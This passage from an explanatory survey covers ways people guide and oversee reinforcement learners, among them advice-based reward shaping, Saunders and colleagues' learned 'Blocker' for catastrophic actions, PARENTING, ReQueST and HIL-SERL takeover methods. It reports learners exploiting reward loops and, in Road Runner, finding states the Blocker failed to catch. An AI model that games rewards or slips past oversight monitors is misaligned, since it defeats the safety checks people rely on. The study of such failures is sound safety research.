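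They tested the conversion on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with the goal in the bottom right corner and advice that rewarded every move right or down. A learner that simply added this reward to the task's own got worse with practice because it found a loop. With the conversion, the learner improved significantly faster than one without advice. In another test, a program had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps. By the end of training, it averaged 9,982 steps with the conversion, 9,511 when it added the advice directly, and 5,115 without advice. In both tests, the advice was good and came from a rule the researchers wrote. In a separate demonstration, *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues let people advise a program live as it learned to play a Mario game.

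*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies an error in the argument. The term left after cancelling is the current potential, not the initial one, so it is zero only at the first step.

The mug robot's loop shows what goes wrong. Suppose the teacher sends 0.5 whenever the robot drives away from the sink, and the robot circles until the values in the second table stop changing. Φ is then about −1.14 for driving away and −0.86 for returning, so the bonus for driving away is 0.75 × (−0.86) + 1.14, or about 0.5. This is the same reward the teacher sent, so circling is again worth 1.14, more than the 1 for delivering the mug. If the robot adds the current potential back before choosing an action, the score for circling falls to 1.14 − 1.14 = 0, while the score for delivering stays at 1.

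Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the error on a two-by-two grid, with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the 2015 method did not settle on the shortest route, even when the learner explored more. Adding back the current potential solved this. But when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice.

For example, suppose both of the mug robot's tables are at zero, the robot drives to the sink, and the teacher sends +1. With a learning rate of 0.3 in the second table, Φ for that drive falls to −0.3. The bonus was zero because it was calculated from the old potential, and the step penalty lowered the Q-value slightly. Driving to the sink now has a score of about −0.31, the lowest of the four actions and below even opening the gripper over the floor. Early in training, praise for a safe action therefore makes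 the robot more likely to try a dangerous one.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed *policy invariant explicit shaping*, or PIES, which keeps the advice out of the reward. The Q-values come from the task's reward alone. The program still learns Φ from the negative of the human reward, but it uses Φ only to choose an action, by picking the one with the highest

Q(s,a) − ξ Φ(s,a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero. In the last example, the +1 would raise the score for driving to the sink by 0.3, as the teacher intended. Once ξ is zero, the advice has no further influence, so it cannot change the policy the robot finally learns.

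PIES found the best route despite the bad adviser, and with good advice it learned faster than an unadvised learner on the large grid and the pole-balancing task. Knox and Stone had earlier found, similarly, that TAMER's predictions helped more when they influenced the choice of action than when the program added them to the reward. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose how quickly the advice faded based on its quality, removing bad advice after five episodes and good advice after 50 on the small grid. They knew in advance whether the advice was good, which a household robot would not.

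### Recent work

By 2026, researchers no longer relied on the 2015 guarantee. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records the original claim but groups the method with policy shaping and COACH, whose support comes from experiments.

In several later methods, people supply the knowledge before training instead of pressing a button during it. In the thesis that describes the Nao experiments, Suay inferred an extra shaping reward from human demonstrations. In a simulated maze and a Mario game, the resulting learners collected more reward than earlier programs that learned from demonstrations. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires even less human effort. A person writes a short description of the goal, and the method uses a vision-language model, which handles images and text, to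 create the potential. However, the description may leave out dangers on the way to the goal.

Robot researchers do not always use potentials, partly because good ones are hard to design. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) cites this difficulty and instead adjusts the weights of several auxiliary rewards as the robot's abilities change. The guarantee covers those rewards only if they happen to have the form of potentials. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives another way to add action-dependent bonuses and proves that the best policy stays the same under fewer assumptions than earlier methods needed. The method is for reward shaping in general and was not designed for human teachers.

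### Why the best policy is not enough

All these guarantees concern the policy the robot ends up with, so they don't limit the damage it does while learning. Suppose a teacher using look-ahead advice mistakenly assigns a potential of 0.5 to opening the gripper over the floor, while the other actions have scores of zero. The first broken mug lowers the action's score to 0.05, which is still the highest, and the second lowers it to about −0.27. If the potential is 2, the robot breaks four mugs before another action scores higher. With either potential, it can still learn the best policy eventually.

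PIES fades out all of the teacher's advice, including correct warnings, so the robot may later try a dangerous action for the first time, as it may when a teacher leaves. A fixed potential in look-ahead advice is safer in this respect because its warnings about untried actions do not fade.

Even a fixed warning fails if the task's reward omits the danger. Suppose the direct way to the sink passes a sleeping cat, and a detour takes two more steps. The programmer did not think of the cat, so the reward has no penalty for hitting it. The direct way is worth 0.71 and the detour about 0.33. The teacher gives the direct way a potential of −1, so the robot usually takes the detour. When it occasionally picks the direct way at random, the score for that way moves closer to 0.71. After five such drives, the score is 0.42, and the robot prefers the direct way from then on.

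Here the method kept advice from changing the best policy, as its designers intended. But the best policy needed to change, because the teacher knew something that the programmer did not. A plain penalty of 1 for taking the direct way, with no potentials, would keep the trained robot on the detour. However, the robot would still receive the penalty only after driving past the cat.

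## Checking an action before the robot carries it out

A person who sees what the robot is about to do could protect the cat by refusing the action. Sophie's teacher could point to an object but could not refuse an action. Knox's robot announced its next move and the teacher could object, but the objection might not stop it. Saunders and colleagues gave the person the final decision, in a scheme they call *human-intervention reinforcement learning*.

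### Blocking dangerous actions

At each step the learner proposes an action, and the person checks it before the robot carries it out. The person allows any acceptable action, even a clumsy one. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty, instead of the usual reward, for the action it proposed.

Suppose the untrained mug robot proposes to open its gripper over the floor. The person keeps the gripper shut, and the program gives a penalty of 1. With all Q-values at zero, the value of opening the gripper falls to −0.3, as it would if the mug had broken, but the mug is intact. The person's feedback is about an action the robot has not yet taken, and the algorithm credits it to that action. The algorithm could not do this with the rewards people sent to Sophie.

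Nobody can check millions of actions by hand, so the program records every proposed action and whether the person blocked it. It then trains a classifier, the *Blocker*, to imitate those decisions. Once the Blocker accurately predicts decisions it wasn't trained on, it permanently replaces the person. It gives each proposed action a score and blocks those above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues set the threshold low enough to miss as few dangerous actions as possible, which meant also blocking some harmless ones.

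The researchers tested the scheme on three Atari games and defined one event in each as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Two of the researchers watched a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours and blocked every catastrophic action. The Blocker then screened actions during 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

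Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still became good at both. In Road Runner, deaths fell by 98%, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

Road Runner was harder because the learner could gain points by dying. A death at the right moment sends the player back through part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner began running along the top of the screen to the corner and waiting there for the coyote. That position looked different from the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training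 data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001.

A Blocker can therefore pass its tests early in training and fail later, when the learner reaches situations that the person never saw. If the task rewards the dangerous action, the learner will also tend to find, by trial and error, the cases the Blocker misses. In Pong, where the forbidden zone is simple, the Blocker stopped even a learner that the researchers had rewarded for entering that zone.

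### Penalties without blocking

The scheme both blocks catastrophic actions and penalizes the learner for attempting them. Saunders and colleagues tested whether the penalty alone would be enough. A person first protected the learner as before. The researchers then stopped the blocking but kept the penalty, so a catastrophic action took effect and also reduced the learner's reward. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the best total reward their learners achieved in an episode, so that a learner could never gain by causing a catastrophe.

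This test favored reward alone, because the learner had already received hours of penalties for actions it never carried out. Catastrophes became far rarer than without oversight, but they never stopped, and in all three games the rate seemed to level off above zero.

To find out why, the researchers counted how often the Pong learner protected by the Blocker still tried to enter the forbidden zone.

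| How the trained Pong learner played | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|
| Still learning, some random choice | 0.012 |
| Still learning, always the likeliest action | 0.079 |
| Learning switched off, some random choice | 0.003 |
| Learning switched off, always the likeliest action | 0 |

Removing random exploration made the attempts more frequent, which suggests that exploration was not their main cause. They fell only when learning stopped. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the learner was forgetting to avoid the zone. Its policy is a neural network, in which the same adjustable numbers affect its choices in every situation. Once the learner avoids the zone, it receives no more penalties there, and training on other situations shifts those numbers until it tries the zone again. Even after the learner had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied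 between one in a billion and three in ten.

With such large swings, the zero in the last row may partly depend on when learning stopped. The Space Invaders result is also weaker than the other two, because the program for that game reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so a few ordinary points could outweigh the penalty. But the main finding does not depend on either of these, and it is a strong objection to relying on penalties.

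Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) saw the same pattern in *Look Before You Leap*, with another algorithm in simulated movement tasks. The learner lost 100 points for each catastrophe and the attempt ended, yet catastrophes continued after its scores had levelled off. Their own method stores dangerous experiences separately from safe ones to counter forgetting, and they report that this alone reduced catastrophes. Separate storage may therefore make penalties more effective than they were in 2017, though it can't prevent a first accident.

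They also tried the reverse, blocking actions without penalizing the attempt. In a task where a puck had to reach a target without touching a barrier, the learner did not settle on the best policy. It learned about the barrier mainly from the collisions that the Blocker failed to prevent. A robot trained this way would be badly prepared to operate with its Blocker switched off.

### How long somebody has to watch

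The person's time depends mainly on how long it takes to collect enough examples of danger. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time the person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which multiply to about 4.4 hours.

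The ratio ρ was that low only because the untrained learner kept heading for the forbidden zone. It rose to about 100,000 once the learner avoided the zone. If the learner had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with dangerous ledges in many rooms, a learner might need 100 million frames to reach all those rooms, and watching it would take at least a year. Saunders and colleagues call constant oversight "prohibitively expensive for current algorithms" in a shorter version of their paper.

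A reckless physical robot quickly gives the Blocker examples to learn from, but the person must stop each accident in time. Someone who stopped 99% of 120 such accidents would still miss about one. A careful robot is safer to watch but may provide too few examples. Saunders and colleagues suggest first letting the robot seek out catastrophes in simulation, or calling on the person only when the robot nears danger or enters an unfamiliar situation.

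The scheme also works only if a person can avert the danger at the last moment. In Pong, the paddle can always move up just before it enters the forbidden zone, but the decisive mistake behind a lost point may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that could be averted at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game. They could also slow the games down, which nobody can do with a swinging robot arm or a falling mug.

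### Asking before acting in unfamiliar places

*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) describes a learner that asks for help itself, so a person need not watch it all the time. Before each step, the program compares its immediate surroundings with those in which it has already asked for guidance. If it has asked f times in similar surroundings, it asks again with probability pᶠ, so it always asks when its surroundings look new. After five questions in similar surroundings, the chance of another is about 3% if p is 0.5 and 95% if p is 0.99.

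The program presents two possible actions, and the teacher, or "parent", chooses one. The parent can also answer "either", or "neither" if both are too dangerous, and after "neither" the program must propose another pair. It stores the answer and trains its policy to predict what the parent prefers. There is no reward to maximise, so the program has no incentive to test an action that the parent has rejected. The program can also record clips of its behaviour and later have the parent choose the better of two.

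Frye and Feige tested this on a small grid representing an island, where the learner had to reach a goal without falling into the water. They trained each version from scratch 1,000 times and counted the deaths before it found the best policy.

| Average per training run | Deaths | Questions before acting | Questions about recorded clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
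| Preferences about clips only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Asking first, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Asking first, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

Learning directly from preferences removed about 98% of the deaths without any questions asked in advance. The cautious version, which also asked before acting, then reduced deaths from 47 to 0.6. It asked about as many questions as the version that used only clips (49 compared with 51), so the timing of the questions mattered more than their number. A question asked before an action can prevent an accident that an answer about a clip would come too late to stop, though the clip may still help prevent the next one.

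However, the parent in these tests was a program that never made mistakes. It had a safe policy and calculated exactly how much better or worse each option was. A person would sometimes be wrong, and next to the water one wrong answer could be fatal. Frye and Feige acknowledge that more realistic tests should drop the assumption of a perfect parent.

Obedience could also limit the learner to the parent's own skill. Frye and Feige's remedy is for the learner to ask the parent about single actions first and longer clips later, so that the parent can see the benefit of a move whose purpose was not obvious. In a garden-watering task, the parent's routine watered about two plants per episode, while the learner eventually came close to the five or more that ordinary reinforcement learning achieved. But the learner needed 1,000 questions at each clip length, and the clips showed actions it had already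 taken.

The method also depends on recognising an unfamiliar place. On the grid, the program compared only the four neighbouring squares, which is enough when the danger is always one step away. A robot that looked only at the floor around it would treat a hallway with a staircase at the far end as familiar. For complex surroundings, Frye and Feige suggest using a neural network to judge novelty and showing the parent a predicted video of each option.

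### Letting the program check its own forecast

Forecasts matter most when a robot can't stop at once. Xu and colleagues made two versions of their puck task to show this. In one, the puck could brake from top speed in a single step. In the other, its speed could change by at most 0.002 per step, so stopping from its top speed of 0.025 took 13 steps. A Blocker that checks only the next step would not detect a problem until a collision was unavoidable.

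In this method, a person labels states as dangerous or not, and a Blocker learns from the labels. The learner also builds a model of how the world responds to its actions. Before each action, the program uses this model to predict the next several steps under the current policy, and the Blocker estimates the danger of each one. If the highest estimate exceeds a threshold, the program rejects the action and a planner looks for a safer one. For example, estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 would lead to rejection if the threshold were 0.5. The person judges only simple cases, such as whether the puck is touching the barrier, and never sees the predictions.

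Labelling took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for those with a four-legged walker, at roughly a tenth of a second per label. To collect enough dangerous examples, Xu and colleagues sometimes started the learner close to an obstacle. They also withheld the penalty for hitting it so that the learner would not learn to stay away, which would lead to real collisions on a physical robot.

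They compared the method with a version of Saunders and colleagues' scheme that had the same Blocker and planner but no forecasts. Without forecasts, the Blocker worked only in the task where the puck could stop at once, and failed in the other four. With forecasts, there were almost no catastrophes in either puck task. The forecasts reduced catastrophes in the jointed-arm and walker tasks but did not eliminate them. Looking further ahead than the stopping distance made little difference, but someone must know the task well enough to set in advance how far ahead the forecasts need to look.

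If the model wrongly predicts a safe path, the program lets the action through, and no person is there to catch the mistake. Xu and colleagues guard against this by training four models and four Blockers and averaging their estimates. But if one model gives a collision a probability of 1 and the other three give it 0, the average is 0.25, which would be below a threshold of 0.5, so the action would go through. Using the highest estimate instead would be safer but would block more harmless actions.

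The models also guide exploration. The learner receives extra reward for visiting places where the models' predictions disagree, since it has the most to learn there. The program reduces this bonus as the Blocker's estimate of danger rises, so the learner has less incentive to seek unfamiliar situations next to an obstacle.

### Judging behaviour that never happened

A person can also judge the forecasts directly, before the robot acts. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method in which a program generates sequences of behaviour and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A set of neural networks learns to predict the labels, and the robot later plans its actions using those predictions as its reward.

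The program shows the person sequences on which the networks disagree most and sequences unlike any the person has labelled. It also shows the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to expose cases where the networks wrongly approve of something, and the behaviour with the lowest, to supply examples of danger. A robot could learn that dropping a mug is unsafe by showing the person an imagined drop to label.

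In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It trained in the corner near the goal and then started from the corner near the trap. With ReQueST, it recognised every unsafe state and never entered the trap. Two versions that asked only about behaviour in the training corner recognised none of the unsafe states and failed 75% of the time.

Reddy and colleagues designed this test to favour imagined behaviour, because an agent in the training corner would rarely come across the trap. The labels came from a program that knew the right answers, and the queries could show the agent anywhere on the map, even in places it could not reach. In a car-racing game, by contrast, ReQueST worked best when every imagined movement followed the learned model of the world, which came from random driving. A physical robot that gathered data at random might have accidents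 before the person labelled anything, although it could reuse the model for later tasks.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the random exploration and the programmed answers with exploration and answers from people. Their agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena, which it saw from a first-person view. In one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena as safely as they could, and a network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after each action. People spent another ten hours judging clips generated by the network. They drew a curve under each clip, high when the agent was close to an apple and at the bottom when it was too close to the edge.

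The trained ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learner collected all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When the researchers removed the recordings that contained falls and retrained everything, the agent was about as safe, so it did not need to see a fall to learn to avoid one. It still made a few errors when acting on its own.

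This is the best evidence that judging forecasts can make exploration safer, because the researchers counted the accidents and real people supplied the data. But Rahtz and colleagues chose some settings by testing the resulting agents in the actual arena, and the count leaves out those tests. A physical robot could have had accidents during them, and the researchers note that nobody could choose settings this way in a real-world task.

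The forecasts were often blurry. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes degraded into patches of colour. In another version of the task, the agent had to avoid touching certain red blocks, and the model generated blocks in arbitrary places if the first image did not show the real ones. Judges had instructions to give a neutral score when a clip was too blurry to follow. That makes sense for an apple, but it also means that a forecast of danger is treated as harmless if it is too blurry to read.

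Some accidents happen with no visible warning that a person could label. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, a situation that goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest training the model on plastic cups and hoping that it generalises. The mug robot has the same problem, since the last frame before an accident looks like any other frame of a robot carrying a mug.

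Having people judge forecasts also did not remove the loops that Knox and Stone found. The curves alone would have rewarded the agent for standing next to an apple forever, so the researchers added a bonus of 100 each time the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple has gone. The agent sometimes collected this bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and turning back.

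### Applying one correction to several future states

The judges in ReQueST do most of their work before the robot acts. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) instead show forecasts to a person while the learner is practising. In their driving simulator, a line of dots shows where the car will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it repeats its current action. The dots are green if the path is safe and red if it leads to a collision. The person can take the controls at any moment, and the forecast refreshes every second.

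Suppose the dots run into a parked car and the person steers left. The program imitates the steering, and it also records that steering left was better than driving straight on. It applies this preference to the current position and to the next few predicted positions, which are closer to the parked car and which the learner never reached. Each record lowers the following loss as the person's action a⁺ becomes more likely than the learner's own action a⁻ in state s:

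−log σ(β log π(a⁺|s) − β log π(a⁻|s))

Here π is the policy, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The teacher sends no reward, but the learner finds out from one intervention what to do in several situations it has not yet met.

The number of predicted states, L, involves a compromise, because the right correction now may be wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the trained policy falls short of the person's by at most an amount that grows with

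√(ε + δ₁) + δ₂

Here ε is the remaining training error, δ₁ measures how poorly the copied corrections fit the predicted states, and δ₂ measures how much the states in the training data differ from those the learner visits. A larger L reduces δ₂ but increases δ₁. In the driving task, four steps worked best, and much longer copies made the policy worse.

Five students with driving licences trained the program. After 10,000 steps, or about 12 minutes, it completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best of the other methods that used human takeovers. The students controlled the car for 29% of the training steps, compared with 49% for that other method. Tests with a simulated expert suggest that the copied preferences produced much of the improvement. The program completed 81% of its test drives with the full method and 42% with imitation alone, even though the expert took over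 by the same rule in both.

It is less clear how much safer the training was, because Cai and colleagues plot the safety cost of training only for their own method. They compare it with the others on success, distance and the amount of human help. Fewer interventions do not necessarily mean safer training, since the students also took over when the car was merely driving illegally or in a way they disliked.

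The method tolerated forecast errors fairly well, at least on average. When the researchers added random noise up to a quarter the size of the predicted state, the method still outperformed the alternatives in driving and in a simulated table-wiping task. In a harder task with a simulated robot arm, it tolerated half as much noise. Using a simple forecast that assumed all other traffic was standing still reduced success only from 81% to 78%.

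These averages may hide the errors that matter most for safety. If another car pulls out, a forecast that assumes stationary traffic will still show green dots, and a person who has come to trust them may react later than someone without a forecast. A false alarm is less dangerous, because the person only takes over unnecessarily. But the program then wrongly records the learner's harmless action as the worse choice in several predicted states.

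### From simulation to physical robots

None of these six groups tried its method on a physical robot. Saunders and colleagues used video games, Frye and Feige used grids, and the others used simulations. The simulations also permitted delays too long for a robot. For example, Rahtz and colleagues' agent needed about 15 minutes of computing on 50 machines for a 15-second episode.

Robot operators already use forecasts. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes showing a planned movement as a transparent copy of the robot, so that the operator can check for collisions before the real robot moves. In this system, the robot does not learn from the operator's check.

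*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses a similar preview in robot training. The operator wears a headset that shows the gripper's predicted path as coloured spheres. In one task, the robot must pick up a carrot and put it in a pot. If the spheres miss the carrot, or lead to the pot before the robot has grasped it, the operator holds a trigger and guides the arm by hand until the predicted path looks right again. The robot's later training treats the correction as a preference, much as Cai and colleagues' program does.

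The Blocker also has successors on physical robots. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), a robot hand with 16 joints learns to predict whether a person is about to take over, and its training treats a likely takeover as a risk to avoid. In *UniIntervene++*, a program that learns alongside the robot decides when to correct it and which correction to make. *UniIntervene++* still keeps a person ready to take the controls, whereas Saunders and colleagues let the person leave once the Blocker had passed its tests.

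## Taking over the controls during real-robot training

People who supervise a physical robot's training now usually take over the controls instead of sending rewards or blocking individual actions. Researchers disagree about how the robot should use each takeover to improve its policy. Some treat it as criticism of what the robot just did, some as praise for what the person did next, and others as a demonstration to copy.

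### The HIL-SERL loop

Most recent work on takeovers builds on HIL-SERL, a training system that Luo, Xu and colleagues described in *Science Robotics* in 2025. The teacher first records demonstrations, often about 20. The robot then practises, using camera images and the position of its arm to choose small movements several times a second. A separate program checks the images and gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The teacher holds a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that moves in every direction. While the teacher pushes it, their movements replace the robot's.

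The program stores every step, whoever was in control, and assigns no reward to the takeover itself. It also copies the teacher's steps into a second store, alongside the demonstrations, and draws half of each training batch from each store. If the first store holds 10,000 steps and the second 1,000, the learner trains on each of the teacher's steps about 11 times as often as on each of the robot's own. The learner then updates its Q-values and its policy, both neural networks, using a rule related to Q-learning.

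Luo and colleagues reported near-perfect success after one to two and a half hours of training on tasks such as fitting a memory module into a computer's motherboard. Competitors who re-ran the system got lower and more varied results. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 58.0% for the system on five tasks after an average of 81 minutes, ranging from 85% for pressing down a toaster's handle to 10% for moving a part from one peg to another. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 81% on five other tasks. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), which allowed 45 minutes for most tasks, reports 94% for fitting a peg into a hole at varying angles but 0% for routing a cable around a post and plugging it in.

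The same laboratory can also get different results. On a tube-insertion task, HIL-SERL succeeded 60% of the time in Deng and colleagues' tests and 85% of the time in *UniIntervene++*, a paper by several of the same researchers. On a whiteboard-wiping task, humans controlled 30.5% of the steps in the first paper and 63.1% in the second. If a new method beats HIL-SERL by ten points in a single comparison, part of that lead may therefore come from HIL-SERL doing unusually badly in that run.

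In these runs, the average share of steps under human control was 34.3% for Deng and colleagues, 47.1% for Liu and colleagues and 54.0% in *UniIntervene++*. Later researchers have mainly tried to reduce this share.

### Criticising the steps before a takeover

When a teacher rescues the robot from a mistake, the learner can overvalue the mistake. Suppose the mug robot drifts off course, the teacher takes over, and the mug reaches the sink ten steps after the mistake. With gamma at 0.98, the value Liu and colleagues use, the final reward of 1 is worth 0.82 at the time of the mistake. If the learner credits the mistake with that value, it will rate drifting off course almost as highly as driving straight. That estimate would be accurate if the robot could make the same recovery alone, but early in training it usually can't.

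RLIF, a method from 2024, avoids this by giving a negative reward to the action that prompted the takeover. The corrections don't need to be good, because the method only needs a record of when the teacher stepped in. Saunders and colleagues gave a similar penalty for blocked actions, but in RLIF the robot has already carried out the action.

A teacher needs time to react, however, so the last action before a takeover may not be the mistake that prompted it. Iavorskaia and colleagues therefore penalise the last three actions. With their settings, the penalty is 0.05 for the action just before the takeover, 0.03 for the one before it and 0.018 for the one before that, while the reward for success is 10. The robot takes seven actions a second, so the three penalised actions span less than half a second. The penalties apply only to the first two takeovers in an episode, so that frequent takeovers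 do not make the whole attempt look worthless.

Iavorskaia and colleagues also train the robot on the correction itself. Their robot first learns a policy by copying demonstrations, then keeps that policy fixed and trains a second one to adjust its movements. If the fixed policy would move the gripper 10 millimetres to the right and the teacher moves it 7, the second policy should learn an adjustment of 3 millimetres to the left. On the easier peg task, the full method reached 100% success in eight minutes. Without the penalties, it reached 92% after 30 minutes, and without copying the teacher's adjustments, only 20%. In this one task, the timing of takeovers helped, but the movements the teacher demonstrated helped much more.

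Liu and colleagues try to find where the trouble began. A small network learns from the demonstrations to estimate how far along the task is. After a run with a takeover, the program looks for the point where estimated progress fell, and lowers the values of the robot's actions from there until progress resumed or the teacher stepped in. The size of the reduction is

max(Q(s, robot's action) − Q(s, teacher's action), 0)

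where s is the state in which the teacher took over. If the robot's action has a Q-value of 0.7 and the teacher's 0.5, the reduction is 0.2 for the last action in the bad stretch, shrinking to 0.01 for the first. If the teacher's action already has the higher value, nothing changes.

The method raised average success from 58.0% to 82.5% and cut the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%. Its effect on the accuracy of the Q-values is less clear. In the bad stretches, HIL-SERL's estimates were 0.02 to 0.11 higher than the actual return. The corrected estimates were 0.04 to 0.15 too low, a larger error in four of the five tasks. That may still be an improvement, because the actual return includes the teacher's rescue, and the value should be lower for a robot that would have failed alone.

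### A bonus for the correction

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and adds a reward bonus to the teacher's actions. The bonus goes to the movement the teacher chose, whereas when people rewarded Sophie's empty bowl, the algorithm credited an action they had not meant. But a bonus in the reward can spread to earlier steps, and the step before a correction is usually a mistake.

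Suppose the mug robot is carrying the mug in the middle of the floor and wrongly drives back to the table. The teacher takes over and drives it to the middle again, which earns a bonus of 0.5. Delivering the mug at the sink is worth 1. If gamma is 0.75 and we ignore the step penalty, driving from the middle to the sink is worth 0.75.

With a single set of Q-values, the correction at the table is worth 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.75, or 1.06. The mistake that led there is then worth 0.75 × 1.06, or 0.80, which is more than the 0.75 for driving to the sink, so the robot learns to go back to the table. If the teacher always corrects it the same way, the two values raise each other until the mistake is worth 0.86. Knox and Stone found the same loop with praise, but here it occurs without the teacher giving any praise.

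Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates and moving each towards its own target:

Q_task(s,a) → r + gamma Q_task(s′,a′)

Q_opt(s,a) → r + b + gamma Q_task(s′,a′)

Here b is the bonus, which is zero unless the teacher made the move, and a′ is the action the policy would take next. The first estimate never includes a bonus. The second, optimistic estimate includes the bonus for the current step but takes the value of all later steps from the first. The robot uses the optimistic estimate to improve its policy.

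In the example, the task estimate for driving from the table to the middle is 0.56, so the mistake has a value of 0.75 × 0.56 = 0.42 in both estimates. Only the correction has a higher value in the optimistic estimate, at 1.06. The robot learns to leave the table if it is already there, but has no reason to drive there.

With a single estimate and gamma at 0.75, the mistake becomes the better choice once the bonus exceeds 0.44. With gamma at 0.97, the value Iavorskaia and colleagues use, a bonus of 0.06 is enough. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation. Success was stable across that range with two estimates but fell at the higher bonuses with one. On a 20-by-20 grid, a single estimate spread the bonus to every square the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck.

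They also argue that the bonus fades by itself, because the teacher's steps make up less of the stored data as takeovers become rarer. This can be slow. If the teacher controls 20% of the first 5,000 steps and none of the next 5,000, a tenth of the stored steps still carry a bonus. Until the bonus fades, the method favours whatever the teacher did during takeovers, including clumsy movements.

On a physical arm with one teacher, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10 to 50% higher than the comparison methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The three tasks were putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Each test of a trained policy had only 10 to 20 attempts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

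### When people step in, and how well they do it

Teegavarapu and colleagues based their method on a study of eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated arm as it trained with HIL-SERL on three tasks, for a total of 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task and used its values to judge every action.

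The robot's action just before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps had usually stalled or reversed. This is a problem for RLIF, whose penalty is based on the assumption that the last action was at fault. In a later test with four people and two simulated tasks, RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available, while Q-OIL did best of the six methods.

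Stalled progress is still a poor guide to when a particular person will step in. On held-out data, a rule based on stalled progress predicted 61% of interventions, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right. A rule based on the quality of the current action did worse, with 45% and 11%. The finding may also partly reflect the participants' instructions. The researchers first taught them when to intervene, and describe them as stepping in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

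Nothing in the simulation could break, so nobody had to step in to prevent damage. With a real mug, people might take over much earlier. If they waited for a stall, they could do little to prevent sudden accidents, because the robot can drop a mug in one step and a stall takes several steps to notice.

The corrections were often poor. By the reference values, the task would take 3.16 times as long after a typical correction as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the teacher took control. The teacher's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections, depending on the teacher. Liu and colleagues' method always lowers the value of the robot's action relative to the teacher's, so it would often be wrong with teachers like these.

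These measures count only distance from the goal. Pulling the arm back to avoid a collision moves it farther from the goal, so it would count as a bad correction under the reference values. The figures therefore show that corrections are unreliable examples of how to finish the task, but they do not measure how well people keep a robot out of danger.

The study also shows that comparisons between learning methods can depend on when a simulated teacher steps in. With a simulated teacher that stepped in when progress stalled, six methods ranked in the same order as they did with the four real people. When the simulated teacher reacted to single bad actions, the results favoured HG-DAgger, a 2019 method that trains the robot to copy the teacher's corrections. HIL-SERL did better when the simulated teacher stepped in at random.

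*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a teacher aims only for safety. A robot arm had to pick up a sandbag and put it down in the right place. Normally the teacher moved the arm back towards the right path, but in one version the teacher only moved it out of danger. The success rate fell from 66% to 30% for SiLRI, which pulls the policy towards an imitation of the teacher, and from 68% to 52% for OHP-RL, which treats a correction as a sign that the teacher's action was better than the robot's.

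OHP-RL moves the policy towards the teacher's action and away from the rejected one. A number between 0 and 1, which a network learns for each state, sets how strongly. At a takeover, its target is

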